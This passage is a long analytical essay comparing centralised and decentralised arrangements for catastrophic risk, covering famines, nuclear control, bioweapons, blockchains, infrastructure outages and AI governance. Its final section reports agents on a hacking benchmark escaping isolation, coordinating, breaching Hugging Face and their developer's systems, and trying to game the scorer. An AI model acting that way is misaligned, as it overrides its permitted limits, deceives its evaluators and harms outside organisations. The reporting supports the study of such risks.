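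Meng and colleagues estimate that the rigid quotas caused 32–43% of the deaths. The main rival explanation is political zeal during the Great Leap Forward, Mao's campaign to collectivise farming and industrialise quickly. Meng and colleagues tested this explanation with measures such as the size of earlier political purges and the growth of steel production. Zeal had been no higher in the more productive provinces, and productivity explained much more of the variation in deaths than zeal did. Officials may have falsified the statistics, so the researchers also used the 1990 census to count the survivors from each birth year in 511 counties. They found the same pattern.

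This is strong evidence against rigid central control, but weaker evidence for independent provinces. In the example, both farming regions would have had enough to eat without a central government, but the city would have starved unless it could buy grain. The central government also ended the real famine by sending its grain reserves to the countryside and importing more grain. It then kept the quota system but cut its share of the harvest from almost 30% in 1960 to about 10% by 1965. No famine followed, although no later harvest fell as sharply as in 1959. China had richer neighbours throughout, so the outside examples that Caplan expected to weaken totalitarian regimes evidently work too slowly to stop a famine.

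### One empire and many states

*Unified China and Divided Europe* (Ko, Koyama and Sng, 2018) examines the effects of unity over a much longer period. A single authority ruled China for 1,008 of the years between AD 0 and 1800. Europe had 37 states in AD 600 and 114 in 1300. After Rome fell, no empire held a large part of the continent for more than a few decades.

They attribute the difference partly to the direction of attack. China's greatest danger came from nomads on its northern border, and no small state could afford to defend itself against them on its own. Europe faced smaller threats from several sides, which favoured separate armies. An empire with no comparable neighbours could also spend less on defence and keep taxes low. In 1750, European governments collected an average of 58 grams of silver per person, about 27% of the cost of bare subsistence. China collected 11.8 grams,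 or about 6%.

But when the empire collapsed, the losses were huge. Ko and colleagues count five wars in China before 1750 that each killed more than five million people, and only two in Europe. China's population fell by about 30 million, or a third, between 1223 and 1292, during the Mongol invasions. It fell again, by up to a quarter, when the Mongol dynasty ended. European states fought each other more often, but their wars seldom destroyed whole societies. This is roughly the pattern the hundred-unit example predicts.

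The nomads make this comparison hard to interpret. They pushed China towards unity but also took part in its worst collapses, and most of Europe was further from the steppe, so a divided China might have suffered just as badly. One piece of evidence against this is that China's population was no more variable than Europe's before AD 400, when both had empires, or between 400 and 600, when both were fragmented. The difference appeared only after China reunited while Europe stayed divided.

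The figures are also unreliable. Ko and colleagues call the data on war deaths before industrialisation "highly speculative", and a collapsing government stops counting its people accurately. Chinese official records show the population falling from over 50 million to 7 million after the Han dynasty, but a modern estimate for the late third century is 23 million.

Europe's borders did not protect it from disease. The Black Death of the fourteenth century killed perhaps a third or more of Europeans, and Ko and colleagues identify it as the continent's only general population collapse after the fall of Rome.

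Division also led to wars, which became deadlier as weapons grew more powerful. The Thirty Years War of 1618–48 was as deadly as the worst wars in China. In 1914, alliances turned a dispute between Austria-Hungary and Serbia into a war between five great powers in about a week. The two world wars together probably killed more than 70 million people. Europe's division therefore looks safer if the comparison stops in 1800 than if it continues to 1945. Unity did not keep China safe in that period either, since the Taiping Rebellion of 1850–64 killed perhaps 20 million people inside a single empire.

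### The Irish potato crop

By the mid-1840s about three million people in Ireland ate little but potatoes, and many of them grew the same variety, the Lumper, though no authority had told them to. Farmers grew each year's crop from pieces of old tubers, so the plants were genetically almost identical. Potato blight arrived in 1845. By 1851 about a million people had died, and at least another million had emigrated.

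The microbe was uniform too. Yoshida and colleagues (2013) compared the genomes of modern blight with those of blight from dried leaves collected in Europe and North America from 1845 onwards. All the historical strains belonged to one lineage with very little diversity, which survived for at least 50 years (Birch and Cooke, 2013, *The early days of late blight*). One lineage was therefore enough to ruin the crops of many farmers who had made their decisions separately.

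The crop's uniformity explains its loss better than it explains the number of deaths. Blight also destroyed most of the potatoes in Belgium and the Netherlands in 1845, but deaths there were in the tens of thousands. The Irish poor depended more heavily on potatoes and had less money to buy other food. The British government, which ruled Ireland, also closed its soup kitchens in 1847 and left most further relief to Irish taxpayers. More generous relief could have saved many people even with the same crop losses.

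### The plan to put nuclear weapons under one authority

In 1946 only the United States had nuclear weapons, and it offered to give them up to an international body. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes how this offer developed and why it failed. A committee led by Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power company, produced the first version in March. The committee's scientific advisers included J. Robert Oppenheimer.

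The 1946 Acheson–Lilienthal Report proposed that a United Nations authority own all the world's nuclear raw materials and carry out every activity that could lead to a bomb. The authority would spread its plants among many countries, so that no country could seize them all if the agreement broke down. The plan therefore combined highly centralised control with dispersed infrastructure.

The arrangement would have made cheating easier to recognise. A government would have broken the rules just by having its own uranium enrichment plant (Carnegie Endowment, 2005), so inspectors would not have needed to prove what the plant was for.

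Bernard Baruch, the financier whom President Truman chose to present the plan in June 1946, made it harsher. Violators would face swift punishment, possibly a nuclear attack, and no country could use its Security Council veto to escape it. The Soviet Union would also have to reveal its uranium resources before the United States gave up anything important. The Soviet Union responded with a plan to destroy all nuclear weapons within three months, keep the veto and let each country punish its own violators. In December, ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for Baruch's plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

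Zaidi and Dafoe think there were more than enough reasons for the plan to fail. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have exposed Soviet secrets. Any order of steps would have given one side an advantage if the process had stopped halfway. Many American officials expected their monopoly to last for years, partly because General Leslie Groves, who had directed the bomb project, thought the Soviet Union lacked good uranium. Vanity also played a part, since Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for Acheson and Lilienthal. But Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that wiser officials would have succeeded unless political circumstances had been very different.

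The Soviet Union tested its first nuclear bomb in August 1949. Together, the United States and the Soviet Union had fewer than 20 nuclear weapons in 1947 and more than 10,000 in 1959. By 1964, Britain, France and China had also tested nuclear weapons.

The original plan might have failed even if everyone had accepted it. Acheson and Lilienthal's committee proposed that the authority supply countries with "denatured" nuclear fuel, which the committee believed nobody could use in a weapon. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that such fuel is not technically possible. A single authority would have made the same mistake in every country it supplied and had to rely on its inspectors to discover it.

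### What weaker controls have achieved

The UN's atomic energy commission closed in 1952. According to *You need to know about the Baruch Plan*, a LessWrong post, the International Atomic Energy Agency that followed in 1957 was much weaker and relied on "partial measures". Los Alamos National Laboratory nevertheless regards today's nuclear safeguards as part of the plan's legacy. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and agree to let the agency inspect their nuclear material. They keep their own reactors and, in some cases, enrichment plants.

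In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today. South Africa dismantled its bombs, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up those they had inherited from the Soviet Union. But Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s while it belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined.

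The treaty was probably only part of the reason the spread slowed. Many countries that could have built a bomb had American protection and faced American pressure not to build one, and Kennedy's warning may have been too pessimistic. Still, the record is evidence against the view that only a central owner could have slowed the spread. The largest danger remained, because the existing nuclear powers kept enough weapons to cause a global catastrophe.

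### A state that cheated and a cult that failed

A biological weapons programme is easier to hide than an enrichment plant, because it uses much of the same equipment as vaccine research. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned such weapons but provided no inspectors. The Soviet government went on to build the largest biological weapons programme in history, which employed tens of thousands of people. It hid much of the work inside Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation.

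In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat, and the Russian government did not admit the military's responsibility until 1992. Foreign governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme largely from defectors, beginning with the scientist Vladimir Pasechnik, who fled to Britain in 1989.

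The case shows a danger of relying on a central authority to prevent misuse. The government that was supposed to enforce the ban was breaking it, and its power over its citizens helped it keep the secret. Under a world government, Pasechnik would have had no foreign country to flee to. But rivalry was also part of the cause. Many Soviet officials believed that the United States was still making biological weapons in secret, a motive that would not have existed in a world without rival states.

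Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, had money, trained scientists and several years to prepare, but its biological weapons failed. In 1993 its members sprayed anthrax from a building in Tokyo, but they had used a harmless vaccine strain and nobody is known to have fallen ill. In March 1995 the cult released sarin, a nerve gas, on the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands. Police had found traces of sarin near one of its compounds months earlier but had not raided it before the attack.

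Aum's failure suggests that a lack of practical skill protected people more than a shortage of money or willing killers. But Aum is only one group, and a skilled individual may not need a group. The FBI concluded that a scientist at a US Army laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001. If so, a state's defensive research had given one person the skills and materials that Aum lacked. Centralising dangerous knowledge means that fewer people have it, but each of them becomes a greater risk.

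### One institution for AI, or several

Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, looked for lessons in the history of trade, environmental and labour agreements. They define centralisation as the degree to which a single global institution oversees a set of AI issues.

They found two advantages in a central body. It has more influence. For example, negotiators of environmental treaties avoid trade restrictions for fear of conflicting with the rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO). A central body is also cheaper to take part in, which matters to poor countries and campaign groups that cannot send experts to a dozen forums. Without a central body, agreements can work against each other. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged the use of hydrofluorocarbons as replacement chemicals even though they are powerful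 greenhouse gases, and governments took decades to correct this.

But large institutions are slow to agree. Nineteen countries negotiated a 26% cut in tariffs in eight months in 1947, while the 125 parties to the round of talks that began in 1986 needed 91 months to agree on a 38% cut. One of the most advanced language models 91 months before October 2026 was GPT-2, which could write a few plausible paragraphs. Broad membership also tends to weaken the rules. Negotiators left most legal obligations out of the Paris climate agreement so that the United States could join without a vote in the Senate.

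Cihon and colleagues are less sure about the effects of letting countries choose between forums. Rich countries moved intellectual property negotiations from one body to another, and finally to the WTO, despite protests from developing countries. But supporters of a landmine ban used the same freedom to leave a slow forum and create their own treaty.

They conclude that an institution's design matters more than whether it is centralised, and that a badly designed central body could be "a fate worse than fragmentation" because it would block better ones. In 2020, before most of today's AI diplomacy, they recommended watching whether the existing bodies learned to coordinate. Waiting has become riskier since then as AI has advanced.

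One of their arguments for several institutions is that the whole system fails only if all of them fail at once. This argument has the same weakness as the hundred-unit calculation, because the institutions may not be independent. A few powerful states belong to most of them and, as Cihon and colleagues acknowledge, can afford to send representatives to every forum. If those states oppose a rule, they can block it everywhere.

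### How far these cases apply to AI

Nobody can study a catastrophe that left no survivors, so the historical record makes every political arrangement look safer than it was. At least two rival powers have had nuclear weapons since 1949 without fighting a nuclear war. If the chance of such a war had been 1% every year, they would have had a 46% chance of avoiding one for those 77 years. The absence of a nuclear war so far is therefore compatible with an annual risk that would be intolerable over several centuries.

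Historians also tend to study central governments when something has gone badly wrong. China's famine of 1959–61 has received far more attention than the bad harvests when central reserves kept people from starving. A fair count would include those harvests and other successes of central coordination, such as the eradication of smallpox.

Zaidi and Dafoe put more weight on how people reasoned and negotiated over the Baruch Plan than on its outcome, because it is a single case and one large shock could have changed the result. The conflict between inspection and secrecy, for instance, would probably arise in any agreement between rivals who feared attack. They also list reasons why AI may be harder to control than nuclear weapons. Private companies develop it, its dangers are harder to picture than a destroyed city, and more of it may always bring a military advantage, whereas extra nuclear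 weapons add little once a country can be sure of retaliating. But they thought in 2021 that the great powers' interests were less sharply opposed than in 1946, and that the powers knew more about each other.

Training the largest AI models takes big data centres, which inspectors could find much as they find uranium enrichment plants. But a finished model is a file that someone can copy and hide, as a laboratory can hide a bacterial culture in a freezer. An authority like the one Acheson and Lilienthal proposed might be able to control the training of new models, but it would struggle to recover a copy that had already escaped.

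## Networks built to work without a centre

Advocates of societies organised as networks assume that dangerous technology, including hidden copies of AI models, will escape control under any political arrangement. They want people, companies and governments to be able to withstand it without waiting for orders.

### Defences that need no commander

Vitalik Buterin created Ethereum, a blockchain (a public record of transactions that thousands of computers keep jointly). In his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*, he proposed "d/acc", short for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. This means speeding up technologies that help defenders more than attackers, and preferring those that don't give more power to a central authority.

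Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, imagines how a decentralised defence might work in a pandemic in 2042. Most buildings filter their air, and people carry pocket air testers that get a software update soon after scientists sequence the virus. About 60% of people put on a mask when the tester beeps and stay at home if they test positive, and the outbreak dies out within two months. If each patient would otherwise infect three others and filtering cuts that to 1.5, masks and staying at home have to prevent only a little over a third of the remaining infections for the outbreak to shrink. The defence works even if many people ignore it, so nobody has to force them, whereas policing that aims to stop the virus from getting out has to catch every attacker.

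In cyber security, Buterin favours formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an essay that presents the funding priorities of the Foresight Institute, a non-profit research organisation, describes a working example called seL4, the small core of an operating system. seL4 gives each component access only to the parts of the computer it needs, and its developers have proved that this isolation holds, so an attacker who breaks into one component gets no further. Systems that used seL4 withstood a test by DARPA, the American military's research agency.

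Buterin's example from the field of information is Community Notes, which lets users of the social network X attach corrections to misleading posts. A note appears publicly only if people who usually disagree rate it as helpful, so no editor has to decide what is true. But only the judgement is decentralised, because X owns the infrastructure and could switch it off.

Buterin argues that decentralised societies do well where defence is easy. He concedes that they do badly where it is hard, and there he expects a war of all against all and eventually rule by the strongest.

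### An off switch for data centres

The objection he found most compelling came from people who work on AI safety. They argue that if AI matches human abilities within three years and far exceeds them three years later, nobody will have time to refit the world's buildings and rewrite its software.

Buterin would start with legal liability. Courts could make users, deployers and developers pay for the damage their AI does. They could perhaps also hold the owners of any equipment the AI hacks liable, which would give those owners a reason to secure it. If liability were not enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years. Every industrial AI chip would need three signatures a week to keep running, one from each of three international bodies, at least one of which would have no military ties. The same signatures would authorise all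 the chips, so the bodies could not let one country's army keep running its chips while shutting down everyone else's. Consumer devices would be exempt.

Since all three bodies must sign, any one can stop the machines. If each has a 70% chance of recognising a real danger, independently of the others, there is a 97% chance that at least one will act. But if each also has a 2% chance per year of wrongly withholding its signature because of a mistake, a hack or blackmail, the world can expect a needless shutdown about every 17 years. The scheme gives large-scale computing a single point of failure and a narrow form of central control.

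He thinks it would only delay the problem. His rule of thumb is that whatever takes a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years.

### Many AIs that check one another

*Multipolar AI is Underrated* argues only that people should explore multipolar futures more than they do. It accepts that such a world could give many people the means to launch devastating attacks, and that some AI or its owner might always be attempting a takeover. It also points out that trying to build a single dominant AI is dangerous, because rival powers, some with nuclear weapons, have a reason to attack first if they believe the attempt is about to succeed.

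The essay describes three starting points. In "Comprehensive AI Services", many specialised systems each do one kind of task, including building new services, so nobody needs to build one general superintelligence. "Cooperative AI" is a field of research on how AI systems can work with people and each other. "Gaming the Future" proposes extending to AIs the contracts, rights and security measures that already let strangers deal with each other safely.

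AI could also make agreements easier. A personal AI might search for deals, negotiate the terms and check that the other side keeps to them. Andrew Critch and colleagues have studied programs that read each other's code before deciding whether to cooperate. Two rivals in an arms race could use such programs to verify in advance that each will disarm if the other does. Current AI is poorly suited to this, because a language model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers that nobody can read like ordinary code. Each side would also need proof that the code it inspected was the code in use.

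The technologist Ramez Naam goes further and argues that spreading AI widely is the safer course. In Naam (2026), an interview in *Plural AI*, he compares AI to the printing press and the Internet, and rejects the comparison with nuclear weapons. He reads out a papal bull of 1501 in which Alexander VI demanded full control of the presses. Naam was born in Egypt under a dictatorship, and he fears concentrated power more than dispersed power. He thinks several competing companies are much less risky than one, and that models anyone can download further reduce the danger of monopoly. He would like developers to use their AIs to check one another's. But he expects computer break-ins to get worse before they get better, because attackers adapt quickly and defenders take time to install fixes.

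Naam says he would change his mind if he really believed that "an AI model by itself could pose a material extinction risk". This condition excludes misuse, such as a person designing a pathogen with an AI's help, because the AI would not be acting by itself. Testing a model before its release might provide the evidence he asks for, which might otherwise come only when the disaster happens.

In an earlier post, *Two AI Futures to Choose From*, he put the burden of proof on those who want a single controlled AI. He wrote that the fear of runaway AI rests largely on thought experiments, while the fear of concentrated power rests on more than a century of history. One reader asked him to imagine "a wonderful diversity of nuclear, biological, and chemical weapons". He describes the historical record fairly, but nothing in that century could copy itself and make plans, so the record is a poor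 guide to how a plural society would cope with an AI that can.

A world of many AIs also has to stay that way, and Buterin questioned whether it would in a 2024 interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours. If AIs improve faster than exponentially, even a small lead widens, and he wondered whether anyone should expect "a bunch of horses that roughly stay within sight of each other".

### Cows, canals and police departments

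The polycentric arrangements Elinor Ostrom studied are the best evidence that people can manage without a centre, because some have lasted for centuries. A 1517 rule in the Swiss village of Törbel forbade anyone to send more cows to the shared mountain pasture than they could feed over the winter, and neighbours could easily see who broke it.

In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom identified principles that the lasting arrangements had in common. They had clear boundaries, so everyone knew who could use the pasture or canal. The rules suited local conditions, and the users could change them. Monitors answered to the users, penalties started small and rose with repeated offences, and people could settle disputes cheaply. The government let the users organise themselves. Where the resource was large, as with some irrigation systems, small groups belonged to larger ones. Michael Cox and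 colleagues reviewed 91 studies in 2010 and found that these principles were well supported.

A polycentric system can include large organisations as well as small ones. Ostrom's studies of American cities found that policing was most efficient where many departments ran their own patrols but only a few agencies ran crime laboratories and radio communications.

Some of her conditions could hold for AI. A few dozen companies with large data centres could monitor one another, much as farmers do. But software has no clear boundary once anyone can download it. Small first penalties also make sense only if the community survives the first offence. A village can impose a small fine on a farmer who grazes one cow too many and a larger one if he does it again the next year, but a small first penalty is no use against someone who has released a plague.

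### How computers agree when some of them lie

Around 1980, the computer scientists Marshall Pease, Robert Shostak and Leslie Lamport proved that some networks need at least 3f + 1 members to reach agreement when f of them lie or fail in any other way.

Suppose a network of n members, f of them hostile, has to choose between two versions of a record. The hostile members might never answer, so the others cannot wait for more than n − f votes. Any two groups of n − f members must have at least n − 2f members in common. If everyone in that overlap were hostile, they could vote for a different version in each group, and both versions would pass. To prevent this, the overlap must always include more than f members, so n − 2f must be greater than f, which means n must be at least 3f + 1.

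With 100 members, of whom 33 are hostile, a decision takes 67 votes. Two groups of 67 share at least 34 members, so at least one of them is honest and will not vote both ways. With 99 members, a decision takes 66 votes, and the overlap could be just the 33 liars. (Networks with unforgeable signatures and guaranteed delivery times can tolerate more.)

The proof assumes that no more than f members go wrong. If 40 of the 100 run the same program, one bug in it is enough to break that assumption. This kind of common-cause failure could also defeat Baran's network.

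### Ethereum's spare programs

The people who help run the Ethereum network, called validators, deposit some of its currency, and their votes count in proportion to their deposits. A block of transactions becomes final when validators with two-thirds of the deposits endorse it. Several teams have written separate programs, called clients, that follow the same specification. Each validator runs two clients, a consensus client that handles the voting and an execution client that checks the transactions.

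| Share of deposits that depends on a client with a serious bug | What can happen |
|---|---|
| Less than one-third | The other validators continue to make blocks final |
| Between one-third and two-thirds | No version can get two-thirds of the votes, so blocks stop becoming final |
| More than two-thirds | An invalid version can become final, and undoing it is very hard |

In December 2025, a bug in Prysm, an Ethereum consensus client with roughly a fifth of the deposits, reduced the votes to about 75% of the total, but blocks still became final. In May 2023, two consensus clients were overloaded at the same time, and blocks twice stopped becoming final, once for about 25 minutes and once for about an hour.

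The network's most popular programs are still above the lower threshold. At the end of 2025, Lighthouse handled voting for about half of the deposits, so the bug that hit Prysm would have stopped finality if it had hit Lighthouse. The execution client Geth had a share of about 80% in early 2024. Many validators switched away from it after a bug in a smaller rival showed the risk, and by 2025 most estimates put Geth at around half or a little less. These shares are estimates because validators don't have to declare which client they run. A bug in either program could halt finality, but neither is popular enough for a bug in it alone to make a false record final.

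Separately written programs can still share a mistake. In February 2025, developers tried out an upgrade on a test network called Holesky. Three execution clients from different teams had the same wrong address in their settings, and most validators endorsed an invalid block. The network took about two weeks to recover.

### How centres grew back

The 3f + 1 rule counts members, but on an open network one person can pose as thousands. Clifton, Blythman and Tulusan call it "relatively straightforward" for one person to control many accounts in *Is Decentralized AI Safer?* (2022). Bitcoin therefore weights participants by their computing power, and Ethereum by their deposits. Under both methods, creating extra accounts brings no extra influence, but control goes to whoever can afford the most machines or currency.

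Bitcoin's miners compete to add the next block to the record, and the winner gets a reward. The network adds a block about every ten minutes, so a miner with a hundred-thousandth of the total computing power would wait almost two years for a reward, on average. Most miners therefore join pools, which share the rewards and usually let the pool's operator choose the transactions. In 2025, Foundry USA and AntPool together produced about half of all blocks. Anyone who controls more than half of the computing power can block payments or reverse recent ones.

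A pool's power is limited because miners own their machines and can leave. Many miners left a pool called GHash.io when it briefly passed 50% of Bitcoin's mining power in 2014. Concentration has also helped Bitcoin at least once. In March 2013, one version of its software accepted a block that another rejected, and the transaction record split in two. Developers persuaded the operators of large pools to return to the older version, and the split ended within hours. Reaching thousands of separate miners would have taken much longer.

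The Internet followed a similar course. Its basic protocols still let any two computers exchange messages without asking a central authority, but people find websites through a naming system with a single root, which one organisation, ICANN, coordinates. One company, Verisign, keeps the register of all .com addresses. Amazon, Microsoft and Google received a little over 60% of the world's spending on cloud infrastructure in 2025. *Slaying the Dragon* (Balietti, Saggese and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this concentration with the early web, where, as its inventor Tim Berners-Lee put it, "no permission was needed to publish anything". The protocols did not prevent people from gathering on a few platforms.

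Decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs) were supposed to spread control as well as infrastructure. A DAO is a group that keeps its money and rules in programs on a blockchain, and its members vote with tokens they can buy and sell. DAOs can act quickly. One raised over $40 million within days to bid for a rare copy of the US Constitution, and refunded its contributors when it lost.

Votes in DAOs are nevertheless highly concentrated. Balietti and colleagues cite an analysis of 342 DAOs in which voters with more than 5% of a proposal's total vote held 76.2% of the voting power. Turnout averaged about 6.3%, compared with 70–80% in ordinary corporations. At that turnout, just over 3% of the possible votes is enough to win. In a separate sample of 872 DAOs, insiders such as developers and administrators had enough votes, on average, to decide matters alone in about 7.5% of them.

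If voting tokens can be traded, an attacker can buy control. In April 2022, somebody borrowed enough to win a vote at Beanstalk, a DAO that ran a digital currency, and used the vote to empty its funds. Beanstalk lost $182 million even though every computer in the network had followed the rules.

Buterin has since written about the problem of concentration in a December 2025 essay, which ForkLog covers in *Buterin Proposes ‘Adversarial Interoperability’ Strategy to Combat Monopolies*. Adversarial interoperability means building products that connect to a dominant company's platform without its permission, so that users can leave without losing what they have there.

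### When one member can harm everyone

A blockchain's rules let it tolerate hostile members because the honest ones can ignore invalid entries. A network of 100 can keep an accurate record even if 33 members are hostile. But people can't protect themselves from a contagious virus by ignoring it, so if any member could release a pathogen that kills billions, one hostile member would be enough to cause a catastrophe. This is the danger in Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, and it is the main objection to doing without a centre.

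Collective decisions can add to the danger. Clifton and colleagues, who worked for a company that funds decentralised AI, imagine a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) that discovers a plausible route to human-level AI and has to tell its voters before they can decide what to do. If each person who knows the secret has a 0.1% chance of leaking it, the chance of a leak is 1% with a board of ten and 63% with a thousand voters. Clifton and colleagues also warn that an AI could run its own DAO, earn money and buy computing power, and that the blockchain would make it hard to shut down. DAOs have raised money for Ukraine and for dissidents because no government could easily close them, and a misaligned AI would have the same protection.

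Advocates of decentralisation reply that a central authority can cause the disaster it is meant to prevent. Buterin cites Covid-19, which he thinks may have come from research that several governments funded. That origin is unproven, and the Soviet biological weapons programme is a better example. Naam adds that the proposed remedies for misuse make totalitarianism more likely. Both arguments are good reasons to fear central authority, but neither is an explanation of how a network would stop an attacker.

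Their better reply is that a network does not have to stop every attacker if it can make attacks fail. Air filters work against almost any airborne germ, including new ones, and isolating computer components limits the damage from undiscovered bugs. But filters would do nothing against a disease that mosquitoes carry or one that kills crops. They also take years to install, and an attacker could strike in the meantime.

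Buterin's last resort for those years is an off switch for data centres, which puts him closer to Bostrom than it first appears. Both would accept some central control in an emergency, but Buterin would apply it to large computers for a year or two, while Bostrom's panopticon would apply it to everyone indefinitely. The switch would interfere far less with people's lives, and it could slow the training of more dangerous models. However, it would not stop someone who already had a dangerous model small enough to run on a laptop.

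## Failures of deployed computer and AI systems

Buterin's off switch would deliberately give the world's large computers a single point of failure. Companies have already created many such points by accident, usually by buying the same product. Some of these have failed, and the operators have often explained in detail what went wrong. In 2026, the failures began to include AI agents breaking into the computers of outside organisations.

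### Updates that reached everyone at once

In June 2017 many Ukrainian businesses filed their taxes with an accounting program called M.E.Doc. Hackers had broken into the small firm that made it, and on 27 June they used the firm's update servers to send out NotPetya, malicious software that looked like ransomware but permanently destroyed data. It copied itself through the networks of M.E.Doc's customers, including multinationals that only had an office in Ukraine. The American and British governments later identified the hackers as Russian military intelligence, and the White House put the damage at about $10 billion.

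NotPetya forced the shipping company Maersk to reinstall 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers. Andy Greenberg reported in *Wired* in 2018 that Maersk had about 150 copies of the server that records who may use its network. The copies updated one another, so staff could rebuild any one from the rest. NotPetya wiped every copy except one in Ghana, which a power cut had disconnected. Staff carried its data to England and used it to rebuild the network. In terms of the hundred-unit example, Maersk had about 150 units with a beta of almost 1, and it recovered because an accident had made one of them different.

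NotPetya hit organisations that no single party controlled. They were exposed because they, or one of their offices, used the same supplier, and because their computers ran similar software on networks where one infected machine could reach thousands. Companies stopped the spread by disconnecting those networks, often after most of the damage was done.

On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike accidentally sent a faulty update to Windows computers running its security software, which large organisations run on all their computers. The update contained a rule that used 21 pieces of data when the program supplied only 20, and Windows crashed when the program tried to read the missing one. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers crashed, less than 1% of all Windows machines. But they belonged disproportionately to airlines, hospitals and banks, so thousands of flights and many medical appointments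 were cancelled. A supplier's share of all computers can therefore be a poor guide to how much damage its failure would do.

CrowdStrike had sent the update to all customers at once, and afterwards promised to release such updates in stages. If it had started with 1% of the machines, about 85,000 would have crashed before any others received the faulty rule. During a staged release, machines temporarily run different versions, which limits common-cause failures without a second supplier. However, customers in the later stages wait longer for protection against new attacks.

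### Outages at shared suppliers

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out computers and storage. On 20 October 2025 a fault at its data centres in northern Virginia disrupted Snapchat, the messaging service Signal, several British banks and many other services. In its post-mortem, Amazon traced the fault to a program that maintains the list of network addresses for a widely used database. Three copies of the program ran independently in separate facilities so that the system would survive the failure of one, but having more than one copy also made this fault possible. One copy fell behind and wrote an old list over a newer one just as another was deleting old lists, which left the database with no address, so other systems could not find it.

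Some other AWS systems that depended on the database stayed broken after engineers had repaired it. One had such a large backlog that new tasks expired before it could finish them. Failures cascade between interdependent networks in a similar way, although here engineers could clear the backlog.

Cloudflare carries and protects the traffic of roughly a fifth of all websites. On 18 November 2025 a change to a database's permissions doubled the size of a file that its software uses to recognise automated visitors. The file was now too large for the software, which crashed in data centres around the world. Cloudflare has equipment in over 300 cities, but spreading it out gave no protection because every location received the same file. Engineers at first suspected an attack, because the system produced a new file every five minutes and only some of the files were faulty, so the network kept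 recovering and failing again. Less than three weeks later, Cloudflare sent another change to its whole network at once and caused a second, shorter outage.

| Failure | Time to correct the cause | Time to recover | Sense of centralisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | 78 minutes | About ten days for 99% of machines | Uniformity, and one supplier's control over updates |
| AWS, October 2025 | Under 3 hours | Over 14 hours | Infrastructure |
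| Cloudflare, November 2025 | About 3 hours | Almost 6 hours | Infrastructure and uniformity |

Central control spread the damage, but it also helped the companies repair it. Cloudflare could replace the bad file everywhere from one place. CrowdStrike withdrew its update faster than the other two companies corrected their faults, but its customers recovered far more slowly because technicians had to restart many of the crashed computers by hand.

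AI companies have had similar outages. On 11 December 2024 OpenAI installed a new monitoring service that overloaded the systems controlling its servers, and ChatGPT was unavailable for about four hours. Engineers quickly identified the cause but could not remove it without the overloaded systems. During the Cloudflare outage, many people lost access to both ChatGPT and Claude. Someone who kept one as a backup for the other could have lost both, even though different companies trained them on different computers.

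### When the shared part is a model

The first edition of the International AI Safety Report, in January 2025, listed market concentration and single points of failure among the systemic risks of AI. According to the report, only a few companies can afford to develop leading models, so organisations in finance, cyber security, defence and other fields build their services on the same few models. A bug, a bias or a security flaw in a dominant model could make all of those services fail together. The 2026 edition covers a narrower range of risks and no longer gives this one its own chapter.

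The outages support only part of this argument. They show that one fault can disrupt many industries when they depend on a few suppliers, but users notice an outage immediately. If a dominant model kept working but gave subtly bad advice, thousands of organisations might act on it for months before anyone noticed. Having several suppliers would help only if their models made different mistakes.

### The attack on Hugging Face

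An AI agent is a copy of a model that works on a task by itself with tools such as a web browser. In July 2026 OpenAI tested its models' hacking skills on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must break into a piece of software. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep isolated from one another. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

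Some of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI wrote in its report on the incident that no model had ever solved 198 of them. Agents that could not make progress honestly looked for ways to cheat. The agents all installed software through the same internal service, where they noticed one another's activity and began to exchange messages. They eventually got access to the internet. About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, hoping to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

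OpenAI's agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories. They went from access to a single server to administrator-level access on several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. The harm to customers was small. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reports that the only customer content they accessed was five datasets that seemed to be connected with hacking tests. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that agents also broke into OpenAI's own systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets.

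One agent soon took on the role of coordinator, though no person or program had put any agent in charge. Wijk and colleagues estimate that during its active periods it sent about 10% of the assignments on the message board. Other agents passed its assignments on, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work from it directly or indirectly. It also appointed recruiters, who persuaded agents with little of their working budget left to try experiments that would probably ruin their own chances of passing the test but give the others useful information. The investigators think the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even with much more time.

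The agents sometimes duplicated each other's work or got into conflicts, and they never found a general way to fool the scorer in the period that the investigators studied. They had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would examine how each agent had got its answer. OpenAI had not set up any such check, but the agents spent much of their effort trying to get past it, and hundreds of them discussed the problem for days without correcting the mistake.

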